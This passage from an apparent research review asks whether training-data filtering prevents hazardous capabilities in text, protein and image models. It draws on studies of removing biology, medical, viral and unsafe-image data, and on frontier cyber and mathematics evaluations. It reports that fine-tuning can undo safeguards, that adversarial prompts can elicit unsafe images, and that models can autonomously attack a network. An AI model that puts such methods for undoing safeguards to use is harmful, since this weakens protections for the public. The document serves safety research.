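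Multiple-choice scores can also overstate a model's knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. A forecaster who saw that score and assumed random guessing on unknown questions would conclude that the model had learned about 28% of the answers, since 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.46. But a model can get that score without any knowledge of biology. Both of Anthropic's models scored far below 46%, although their test was not limited to biology.

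O'Brien and colleagues therefore built two stricter versions of the test. The first drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868 questions. The second is a cloze test with 1,076 questions. It scores each answer separately by the probability the model assigns to it, adjusted for length, so the model cannot compare the options and eliminate the odd ones.

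### A broad filter on biology

The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues published how their filter works and how much it removes, whereas most companies mention filtering without giving details. The filter starts from a list of technical terms drawn from about 24,000 papers on the proxy topics. The strong version removes any document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a weaker version has a classifier review the flagged documents and removes about half as many.

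Filtered models scored at chance on the cloze test. On the stricter multiple-choice test, they scored below the unfiltered model but above some models with other safeguards. The researchers found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading and non-biological knowledge.

The frequency view predicts this result for recalled facts. The result is only weak evidence against the composition view, because removing one document in twelve takes out a lot of ordinary biology along with the hazardous material. The researchers say they deliberately erred towards removing too much. Redhardt and colleagues' networks also failed when a component was nearly absent from training, and a filter this broad may have left some of the component concepts nearly absent too.

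A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that a model's test score can rise without any gain in knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the papers their list of terms came from to include false biology, then trained filtered models on the result, hoping to make the models' ignorance more durable. The filtered models' scores often went up. Since false statements should not teach true facts, the researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

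### Missing knowledge or hidden knowledge

A model that fails a test may still have the ability, as Park and colleagues found with women in hats. Further training helps to show whether it does, since a little should bring out hidden knowledge, whereas a model that never had the knowledge has to learn it.

Safeguards added after pretraining usually hide a model's hazardous knowledge without removing it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of further training or fewer can consistently undo them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the proxy topics, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards in the comparison. The contrast was sharper when the further training used harmless text from Wikipedia. Models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics, quickly recovered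 their knowledge of the proxy topics, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

The ability did not come back when the researchers trained the models on something else. This is probably the best evidence in the filtering studies that the removed knowledge is gone, since the models apparently had no nearly complete version of the ability that a better prompt could bring out.

The resistance is modest in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of what the models saw in pretraining, and the computing costs little. The text is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's fairly harmless data sets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and they expect that collecting truly hazardous material would take more expertise. They don't know how the effort spent on collecting such material relates to how well a model would learn from it.

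Filtering seems to work less well on offensive text. Other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful documents and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. A scientific fact is precise and comes from few documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge.

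That suggestion is speculative but fits the two views well. Even if insults are removed from its training data, a model can still write one from words it has seen millions of times, but it can't work out an arbitrary measurement by combining familiar words.

### Fragments inside ordinary documents

In 2019, Alec Radford and others trained GPT-2 on English documents. The model also learned some basic French from short French phrases, typically quotations, in a few of those documents.

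The training data contained fragments of French, so the model did not acquire this ability from nothing, even though a count of French documents would have come out at or near zero. The case is therefore more a warning about counting by document than evidence for the composition view. A filter that judges whole documents also misses such fragments, unless it discards a lot of good text around them.

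Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web text. These models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a proxy and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. The stricter version of their method replaces every medical token with a placeholder, and the model is neither given the original token nor trained to predict it.

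They express the result as a slowdown in computing:

slowdown = C / C′,

where C is the computing used to train the filtered model and C′ is the amount an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models the slowdown was about 30-fold when they removed documents and more than 7,000-fold when they removed tokens.

The underlying change in loss is smaller than these numbers suggest. Under the scaling laws that Arora and Goyal use, making a model and its training data ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computing and cuts the avoidable loss roughly in half. By that rough conversion, a 30-fold slowdown leaves a model with about 1.7 times the avoidable loss, and a 7,000-fold slowdown with about 3.8 times. The largest model used much less than 7,000 times as much computing as the smallest, so the 7,000-fold figure probably relies on extending a trend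 line past the smallest model.

Other tests also showed a large loss of ability. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in general science or the humanities, though token filtering slightly reduced their ability in biology. A language model judged the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These models repeated medical words from the question but almost never used them correctly.

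Document filtering affected these answers less than token removal did, and it also gave less protection against further training. Rathi and Radford trained the filtered 1.8-billion-weight model further until it matched the unfiltered one on medical text. This took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that a document filter gave strong resistance to further training, possibly because their filter was so broad.

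When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a few errors made the filter much less effective, with further errors mattering less. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this also weakens some of the abilities it wants to keep.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a much leakier filter. It was meant to remove papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, along with code in the rare programming language Lisp, but it could act on only half of the training data because the rest was unlabelled. On these topics, the filtered models still did as well as the unfiltered model had done after 85% of its training.

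A log-linear trend explains why removing half of the relevant text has so little effect. With the invented slope of 20 percentage points per tenfold change in frequency, removing half lowers a model's performance by 6 points, removing 90% lowers it by 20, and removing 99% lowers it by 40. If there were a threshold instead, the model would learn nothing once the remaining text fell below it. Rathi and Radford's results with wrong labels show no sign of such a threshold in medicine, where the filter weakened as soon as the errors began to increase.

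Even a perfect classifier might remove the wrong text. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for tokens that concern medical knowledge, whereas an ideal filter would remove whatever improves medical capability. These overlap, but some text improves a capability without being about it. For example, the most useful documents for Ruis and colleagues' slope questions demonstrated a procedure and rarely contained the answer. A developer who filters by topic would leave general procedures in the training data, and would usually want to keep them.

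### Viral proteins

Biological models offer a different test of filtering. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in letters that researchers have hidden, much as a text model learns to predict words. Scientists use these models to predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. Many of the models have open weights, and the main safeguard has been to filter viral data out of their training data.

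In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and proteins closely related to them, which made up 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data.

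Filtering made the models worse at filling in viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The researchers also compared the models' rankings of mutation effects with laboratory measurements. Filtering had no statistically clear effect on this agreement in the smaller models, but it lowered the average rank correlation for viral proteins by 0.07 at 650 million weights and by 0.12 at 3 billion.

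The damage was uneven, so an average over all viruses is a poor guide to the effect on any particular one. The retrovirus family accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's drop in performance on the filling-in task. The unfiltered models had also performed best on this family, so there was more performance to lose.

When the researchers removed only some viruses from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those and stayed about as good at the rest. Training on other families did not seem to make up for a missing one. This pattern supports the frequency view, because it suggests that a protein model must be trained on a family, or something close to it, to predict it well.

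But further training restored part of the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins only, which the filter had allowed. Its predictions for viral proteins improved, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one collection of measurements and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Predicting how mutations affect viral proteins evidently requires both general knowledge about mutations in proteins and knowledge specific to viruses.

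Further training on the removed families restored nearly all of the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model. That figure excludes the work of finding and preparing the data. Both views predict that restoring the data will restore the ability, so this result doesn't favour either. It matters more for forecasting open models, because people who have the removed data can undo a developer's filtering, and most of the relevant protein data is public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data.

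They trained each model only once and for fewer steps than the original models of this design, which are themselves relatively weak on viral proteins. In the two largest models, the loss caused by filtering was still growing when training stopped, which suggests longer training would have widened the gap. They also stress that their tests measure prediction and that nobody knows how to convert a change in these scores into a change in biological risk.

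### Whether larger models defeat the filter

In measurements so far, filtering has become more effective as models grow, although it should become less effective if large models are better at combining what they know. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown from filtering increased with model size, Roland and colleagues found a widening gap in text models with up to 5 billion weights, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same on proteins.

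Roland and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A small model uses most of its capacity for general features of language, which it can learn equally well from filtered data, so filtering has little effect on it. A larger model has already learned those features and uses more of its training to learn the details of each topic, but the details of the hazardous topic appear only in the unfiltered data.

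However, the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size is the wrong quantity for forecasting danger, because the harm a model could do depends on its absolute capability. In the protein study, the gap grew with scale, but the filtered model also got better at the filtered task. Scaling from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, or 36% as much (uncertainty range 13% to 60%).

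Rathi and Radford also worry that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses or from a few examples in its prompt. They say future work should test filters on models with more than 7 billion weights.

Gu and colleagues found that a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about fourteen times rarer. A filter that removes 99% of the text stating a fact makes that fact a hundred times rarer. If the same relation held for real facts, a model about 55 times as large would still learn it. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the small models in the study, but a filter's miss rate has to be judged against the size of the model that will be trained on the remaining text.

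Researchers also disagree about whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. Rathi and Radford's larger medical models needed less further training to catch up, as a share of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues' larger protein models needed more, because the filter had left them further behind. Experimental design may explain part of the disagreement. The protein models all trained on the same amount of data, but the larger medical models trained on more than the smaller ones, so the same number of extra tokens was a smaller share of their pretraining.

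### Supplying what the filter removed

The results above concern what a model learned in training, but O'Brien and colleagues also tested what happens when the model can read the missing information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could answer from memory, other people would find hard, and anyone could answer by reading the abstract. The models took the test both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it in the prompt (open-book).

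The filtered models did well on the open-book version. They lacked the facts but could still find the answer in a technical passage, as Kandpal and colleagues' models could with trivia. A forecast based on training-data frequency should therefore specify whether the model will have a search tool.

Filtering may still achieve something when search is available. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search could usually find the same passage without the model, so the model may add little. That argument is strongest for a single fact and weaker if the model can find and connect dozens of passages that the person would not have understood.

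Circuit breaking, unlike filtering, made models fail even when the answer was in the prompt. Adding it to filtering made models more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to direct tampering with their internal activity, and gave similar results on the other tests. No defence in the study withstood further training combined with passages supplied in the prompt. Because filtered models can still use supplied information, the researchers suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could train one filtered version and connect it to a restricted database for approved scientists only.

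The open-book questions were designed to be easy, and a model needed only one passage to answer each. They show that a filtered model can use a fact, but they fall far short of showing that it can carry out a project. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP does not measure biological risk directly, because real tasks may also require a model to interpret images or use tools. Roland and colleagues measured only loss, and the medical and protein studies used short questions and predictions.

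The earlier twenty-step task suggests why this gap matters. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 82% of the time. If a filter removes one fact and the model has to guess between four options at that step, the completion rate drops to about 21%. If a search tool supplies the fact, the rate returns to 82%. But if the filter also removes background knowledge that the model needs at every step, and success per step falls to 90%, the completion rate is 12%, and supplying one passage barely raises it.

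Researchers could test which of these cases is closer to the truth without using hazardous material. They could give a model trained without medical text and an unfiltered model the same textbooks, then compare their work on a long, ordinary medical task, such as writing a rehabilitation plan for a knee injury. If the filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one, its general skills would be enough once it had the facts.

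## Filtering unsafe images

An image filter can be much narrower than the filters for hazardous text. It can remove pictures of knife attacks and keep pictures of knives, kitchens and angry people. Those individual concepts stay common in the training data, so the combination view predicts that the model can still generate a knife attack, while the frequency view predicts that it can't.

### One image generator, seven training sets

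Friedrich and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-weight image generator on seven sets of captioned pictures. They started with 7.94 million pictures made by other image generators, such as FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard, a program that judges whether a picture is safe, labelled 96,000 of them (1.2%) unsafe. Its nine categories include violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. They made a clean set by removing the unsafe pictures, and two other sets by adding extra copies of them to raise the unsafe share to 5% and 9.6%. They also built smaller sets.

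Each finished model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which were written to elicit unsafe images. The table shows how many of the images LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures, with copies | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
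| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Unsafe output rose with the unsafe share of the training data. The absolute rates from three other automatic judges differed, but they were also lowest for the clean model, higher at 1.2% and highest at 5%. Removing the unsafe pictures had no clear effect on automatic measures of picture quality.

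The increase seems to level off, since going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one point. Friedrich and colleagues fit a curve with a ceiling of about 27%. But that curve has four adjustable constants and the seven training sets cover only four different shares, so a good fit is weak evidence for its shape. A log-linear trend of roughly two points per doubling would also fit the data fairly well.

All of the increase came from adversarial prompts. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of each model's pictures were unsafe, so an evaluation using only those prompts would have found no difference between the models. On adversarial prompts, the rate was 18.3% for the model trained on filtered data, 22.8% for the one trained on the original data and 29.2% for the one trained on the data with the highest share of unsafe images. Filtering the original data therefore reduced unsafe output on these prompts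 by about a fifth.

### Share or count

The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output in the set of 8 million and 26.2% in the set of 1 million. When the unsafe share was 1.2% in both sets, the results were similar, although the larger set had eight times as many unsafe pictures. So the share predicted the outcome better than the count did. The set of 100,000 is an exception, with a higher rate of unsafe output than its share would suggest. The researchers suspect that such a small set has too little variety.

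The total number of times a model viewed unsafe pictures, rather than their share of the training set, could be what matters, because a higher share always meant more viewings. Every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 pictures, or 25.6 million viewings in total, and repeated its training set as often as necessary. It therefore viewed each unsafe picture about three times in the large set and about 26 times in the small one.

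To separate the effect of the unsafe share from that of the number of viewings, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model for twice as long on data with an unsafe share of 0.6%. Its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8% during the second half of training. By the end, it had viewed unsafe pictures about as many times as the 1.2% model had after normal training, and that model's rate on the same prompts was 20.0%. This is weak evidence that share matters more than viewings, because the gap is only 1.2 points, each rate has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, and the researchers trained only one model at 0.6%.

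A raw count of unsafe pictures is therefore of little use to a forecaster who does not know the size of the data set. This may also help explain why Verma and colleagues found higher imitation thresholds in a model trained on a larger data set.

### Unsafe content by category

How common a category was did not predict its effect well. Unsafe output was 4.1 points higher when the unsafe pictures in the original data were present. Weapons made up 37.5% of those pictures but accounted for only 0.8 points of the increase, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points.

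Self-harm is a more extreme case. The original data contained only about 200 such pictures. Because the researchers added equal numbers of copies from each category, the set with the highest unsafe share contained roughly 80,000 pictures of self-harm. Their share of the output rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. Copies of the same 200 pictures probably teach a model much less than 80,000 different ones would, but a roughly 400-fold increase still had a very small effect.

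Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to be trained on images of nudity to learn what it looks like, whereas hate and self-harm depend more on the context of a scene. If so, generating nudity is more like recalling a fact, and generating a humiliating scene is more like combining ordinary people and gestures. Weapons don't fit this explanation well, because they also have a specific appearance. The mismatch may arise because LlavaGuard accepts many pictures containing weapons, so a model can learn to draw them even from the clean set.

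### The floor

Of the pictures the clean model produced, 16.6% were still unsafe. This is the floor, the rate that remains after a developer removes everything labelled unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues argue that it remains because the model can compose unsafe pictures from safe ones. They reach this conclusion mostly by elimination, since the floor persisted when they changed other parts of the experiment.

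| Version of the clean model | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| Original | 16.6% |
| Trained only on pictures that all four judges accept | 13.6% |
| Trained on real photographs | 23.1% |
| Three times as many weights | 16.3% |
| CLIP as the text encoder | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP as the text encoder | 9.6% |

The stricter filter discarded another 14.7% of the pictures and lowered the floor by three points. A majority of the other three judges flagged only 1% of the pictures LlavaGuard had accepted, which the researchers consider far too little to explain the floor. But an unsafe share of 1.2% added four points in their main experiment, so 1% is not negligible. The retrained model is better evidence, because its training data contained none of the flagged pictures.

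Even the three-point drop could be due to chance. When the researchers retrained the clean model with different random seeds and generated new pictures, its rate varied from 11.4% to 20.1%. The first row and first column of their published grid are identical, which looks like a copying error. Without them, the range is 13.5% to 20.1%. The results for real photographs and SafeCLIP fall outside this range, but the result for the stricter filter isn't clearly outside it.

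The floor also depends on how many times each prompt is run. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 of the test prompts through the clean model 16 times each. About 16% of the pictures were unsafe, but 43% of the prompts produced an unsafe picture at least once, and only 2% did so every time.

### Other explanations for the floor

Judge error is the most serious alternative explanation. The four judges gave unsafe-image rates of 9.2%, 9.2%, 16.6% and 19.3% for the clean model's pictures. Their estimates of the floor differ by a factor of two, but none is near zero.

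LlavaGuard also seems to misclassify badly drawn pictures as unsafe. It flagged 29% to 34% of the pictures the clean model made a quarter of the way through training, more than it flagged from the finished model with the highest unsafe share. The unfinished model is very unlikely to have been better at drawing unsafe scenes. In a later experiment, too much fine-tuning caused many visual defects in a model's pictures, and the researchers report that these defects led the judge to flag pictures as unsafe.

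Such errors should affect all the finished models about equally, so they matter much less for the comparison between training sets, but they matter a lot for the floor because it is an absolute rate. The 1% rate on ordinary prompts shows that LlavaGuard rarely flags ordinary pictures, but adversarial prompts probably produce stranger pictures that are harder to judge. People could resolve much of this uncertainty by rating a few hundred of the flagged pictures.

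The text encoder is another possible source. It turns the prompt into numbers that steer the image generator, and it was already trained on other data. The "0%" therefore refers only to the pictures, not to the encoder's training data. SafeCLIP is a version of the CLIP encoder that other researchers retrained to suppress unsafe meanings. Replacing CLIP with SafeCLIP lowered the floor from 14.7% to 9.6%, so about a third of it depended on the encoder.

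SafeCLIP may pass on a less accurate version of the request while leaving the generator's ability to draw unsafe scenes in place, so this result doesn't show that CLIP taught the generator that ability. Friedrich and colleagues also tried to remove the difference between safe and unsafe prompts from the original encoder's output, and the floor did not fall. But they removed only one direction in that output, and the relevant information could be spread over many.

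Training pictures made by other models could also carry traces of unsafe material that those models had seen. The test on 1.5 million real photographs suggests that these traces are not the main cause, since the floor rose to 23.1%. The test doesn't show why the floor rose, but real photographs may offer more parts to combine, make the output more realistic, or affect the judge differently. Leftover unsafe pictures are a less likely reason, because the four judges agreed more closely on the photographs than on the generated pictures.

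The fine-tuning results give some support to composition. When the researchers trained the clean model further on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four judges considered safe, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. With SafeCLIP, a shorter round of the same training raised the rate from 9.2% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that the models became better at drawing, and so at drawing the images described in adversarial prompts. They give the same possible explanation for a trend in 17 published generators, whose unsafe output rose by about six percentage points per year of release between 2022 and early 2026.

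However, tripling the model's size left the floor unchanged, whereas larger networks were better at new combinations in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments. Composition probably accounts for part of the floor, but nobody has measured how much. A direct test would be to remove every picture of a harmless component, such as a knife, from the training data and check whether the model stops producing the matching unsafe images.

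### When direct testing is illegal

Child-protection groups worry that a generator could produce abuse images by combining categories of pictures that are each legal. In the United States, generating abuse images is illegal even for a test, and the UK's 2026 Act lets ministers exempt only testers they have authorised. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that developers either test proxies or avoid this kind of testing.

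Their own proxy was the combination of blond hair and eyeglasses. They trained generators on 4,000 photographs of blond people without glasses and up to 4,000 photographs of other people with glasses. No training photograph showed both features, yet the models could generate blond people wearing glasses. With 750 photographs of people with glasses in the training data, about 0.1% of the generated images showed both features, and with 1,000, about 1.5% did.

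This sharp rise resembles the thresholds Okawa and colleagues found with coloured shapes, but it doesn't establish a safe limit. In a related proxy test, Kale and colleagues produced the combination with far fewer examples. Hair colour and glasses are also simple features, and the experiment cannot show how closely the illegal case would follow the same pattern.

Industry policy already accounts for composition. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that joined a set of child-safety principles (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). *Three-Month Report Card* (2024), from Thorn, the child-safety nonprofit that helped lead the effort, gives compositional generalization as one reason to take care with training data. Thorn (2025) advises developers to separate child-related content from adult sexual material in training data.

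The proxy result suggests that this separation requires training a model on only one of the two categories. Removing pictures that contain both would not be enough, because the blond people and the glasses never appeared together either.

Outsiders have little evidence about how well such policies work. Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation of 14 image and video generators, and only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety and abuse material. The other models may have safeguards that their developers have not described. Before the UK's Act passed, Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that existing legal barriers also kept developers from identifying when safeguards fail.

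### Why filtering worked better on text

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered text models scored at chance on a test of hazardous biology, while the clean image model still gave unsafe results for almost one in five adversarial prompts. The difference between text and images is probably not the main reason for this gap, because filtering can also remove recalled content from image generators.

*Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh et al., 2026) mainly proposes a generator with a detachable part for restricted knowledge, but it also compares ordinary generators trained on full and filtered data. The filter covered eleven categories, including weapons and copyrighted characters. When asked for something restricted, the generator trained on full data drew it 29% of the time, and the one trained on filtered data drew it 0.1%. On a separate test of copyrighted characters, the rates were 33% and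 1.2%.

That filter removed every picture it recognised as containing something restricted, about 38% of the data, whereas LlavaGuard removed only the 1.2% of pictures it judged unsafe. The text filter was also broad, so both filters probably removed many examples of the component concepts as well as of their dangerous combinations. Filtering this broadly lowered the generator's score for following detailed prompts from 84.2 to 79.3, while Friedrich and colleagues found no clear loss of quality.

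The tests also differed. A closed-book factual question has one right answer, which the model has to supply. An image prompt can describe the whole scene, so the user supplies the combination and the model only has to draw it. This is closer to an open-book test, on which the filtered text models also did well. A copyrighted character falls in between, because it may consist of common parts, such as a mask, a cape and a suit, but its name alone doesn't specify them.

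A multiple-choice test also has a known score for random guessing, but nobody knows how many pictures the judges would flag from a generator that could not draw anything unsafe. Some of the image floor may come from pictures the judges flagged by mistake.

Further training on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology, but training on a few thousand safe pictures raised the clean image model's unsafe output by almost nine points. A model can learn an arbitrary fact only from data that contains or hints at it, while almost any good pictures can make an image model better at drawing what a prompt describes.

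## Evidence from frontier models

Accurate forecasts matter most for frontier models, the most capable of their time, but these models are also the hardest to use as evidence for either view. Their developers keep the training data secret, so outsiders don't know how often a concept appeared in it or whether a combination appeared at all. Evaluators therefore usually can't tell whether a model recalled an answer or produced it by combining concepts.

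Even a complete count of web text would leave out much of a frontier model's training. Developers use reinforcement learning, which taught some of the small models described earlier to combine skills they already had. They also train models on generated data, such as practice problems and solutions written by other models, which may never appear on the web.

The software around a model also adds ability. Mint Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a version of the ARC reasoning test when the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when the software kept the reasoning and condensed older material instead of deleting it. The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. A cheap piece of added software then closed the gap, according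 to Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026). Neither software change altered the training data, so counting how often concepts appear in it could not have predicted the difference.

### Newly proved theorems

When a search of the training data finds no examples, the result is usually hard to trust, because the search can miss translations, paraphrases and hints. New theorems largely avoid this problem, because mathematicians would not have called the question open if a proof had been available in public text. We can therefore conclude without a search that the complete proof has a frequency of zero.

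On December 4, 2026, OpenAI released six papers in which one of its internal models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if a transformation turns one into the other without tearing or gluing. A stricter standard also requires the transformation to be smooth in both directions. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere by the first standard also matches it by the second. The model constructed a space that matches it only by the first. The release includes a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the checker accepted the central theorem (GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports both the papers and the check).

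The strong form of the frequency view would have predicted failure here, because the finished proof had not appeared anywhere, but its parts were already in the literature. OpenAI gives two proofs. One uses "lasagna modules", a tool that the mathematician Kim Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich in a 2022 paper. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) writes that this proof follows a research program Morrison had helped develop. The other proof uses monopoles, and OpenAI has written that one in Lean. Morrison has started a project to write the lasagna-module proof in Lean too.

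A forecaster who held the composition view would expect this result, except that the view usually starts from common concepts, and a tool from a 2022 topology paper is unlikely to be common on the web. Perhaps a strong model can learn a concept from a handful of papers and still use it in something new. But OpenAI may have trained the model on far more mathematics than the web contains, including generated mathematics, so nobody outside the company knows how rare the tool was in the training data.

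The disproof shows that the model can combine concepts into such a proof, but not how often it succeeds, which a forecaster would also want to know. Outsiders don't know how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve, or how many attempts this one took.

### Why checkable answers matter

Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in every 10,000 attempts. In 50,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one correct proof, which a reliable checker will identify. Without a checker, a user who chooses one attempt at random has a 0.01% chance of choosing a correct proof.

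A fallible checker helps less than people might expect. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and q the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If it accepts every correct attempt, the chance that an accepted attempt is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) · q).

If p is one in 10,000 and q is one in 1,000, this comes to about 9%. Ten of every eleven attempts the checker accepts are wrong, even though it rejects nearly all wrong attempts.

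Checkable answers also help during training, because reinforcement learning requires a way to score attempts. So a model's success in mathematics probably carries over best to harmful tasks where attempts can be checked quickly and easily. Breaking into a computer is often such a task, since it is usually clear whether the intruder has gained access. A plan that someone has to carry out with physical materials is much harder to check, and each test may take weeks.

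### A hardened test network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In earlier networks, the builders planted a weak route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted route. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised it without human help in every completed run (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. As recently as April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

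The models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, so no solution could have been in their training data. They also had no internet access during the test. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI found that both models did "original and experimental security research", forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its networks before.

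This supports the composition view, though less clearly than the theorem does. Zero Energy was new as a whole, but its weaknesses may have resembled many that people had already documented. OpenAI could also have trained the models on similar practice networks.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and no security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. These conditions matter less for choosing between the two views, because they made the task easier without giving the models a solution to recall. AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

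The amount of writing about computer security on the web can hardly have changed much between July and November. A forecaster who counted it would have made nearly the same forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, but one failed every run and the other succeeded in all 12. This is a serious problem for forecasts based on web text. It is less serious for forecasts based on all of a model's training data, since OpenAI may have added a lot of security material that outsiders can't count.

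Part of the jump may come from the ability to recover from mistakes. In a hypothetical attack of twenty steps, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time and gets one try per step will complete the attack about 1% of the time. If the model notices its failures and can try each step up to three times, and the tries are independent, its success rate rises to 99.2% per step and 85% overall. The product formula still holds, but only if the forecaster uses the per-step success rate after retries. A forecaster who used the single-try rate would expect the attack to fail almost every time.

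GPT-6.2 Astra was the faster of the two successful models. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). More time helps with retries, and AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

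Other tests show a more gradual improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' security skills, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59% on simulated attacks that a model had to complete from start to finish. On real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% for easy challenges and from 17% to 39% for hard ones, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group. A forecaster who had only AISI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol would have started from zero, even though that model had already succeeded on some of Irregular's tests.

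noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a technology company's blog, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of software vulnerabilities, but 39% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The drop fits the frequency view, because older vulnerabilities are more likely to have been discussed in the training data. However, the test was rebuilt because the old version had become too easy, so the new problems may simply be harder. The 39% score is hard to explain by recall if the model's training ended before the newer vulnerabilities became public.

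### Inventing a training method

The clearest evidence against the composition view comes from a test in which models mostly failed to invent a new way of training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which was run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch compared the models' work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

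GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's figure would be 35% without a correction for its method's much slower training. Its small gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

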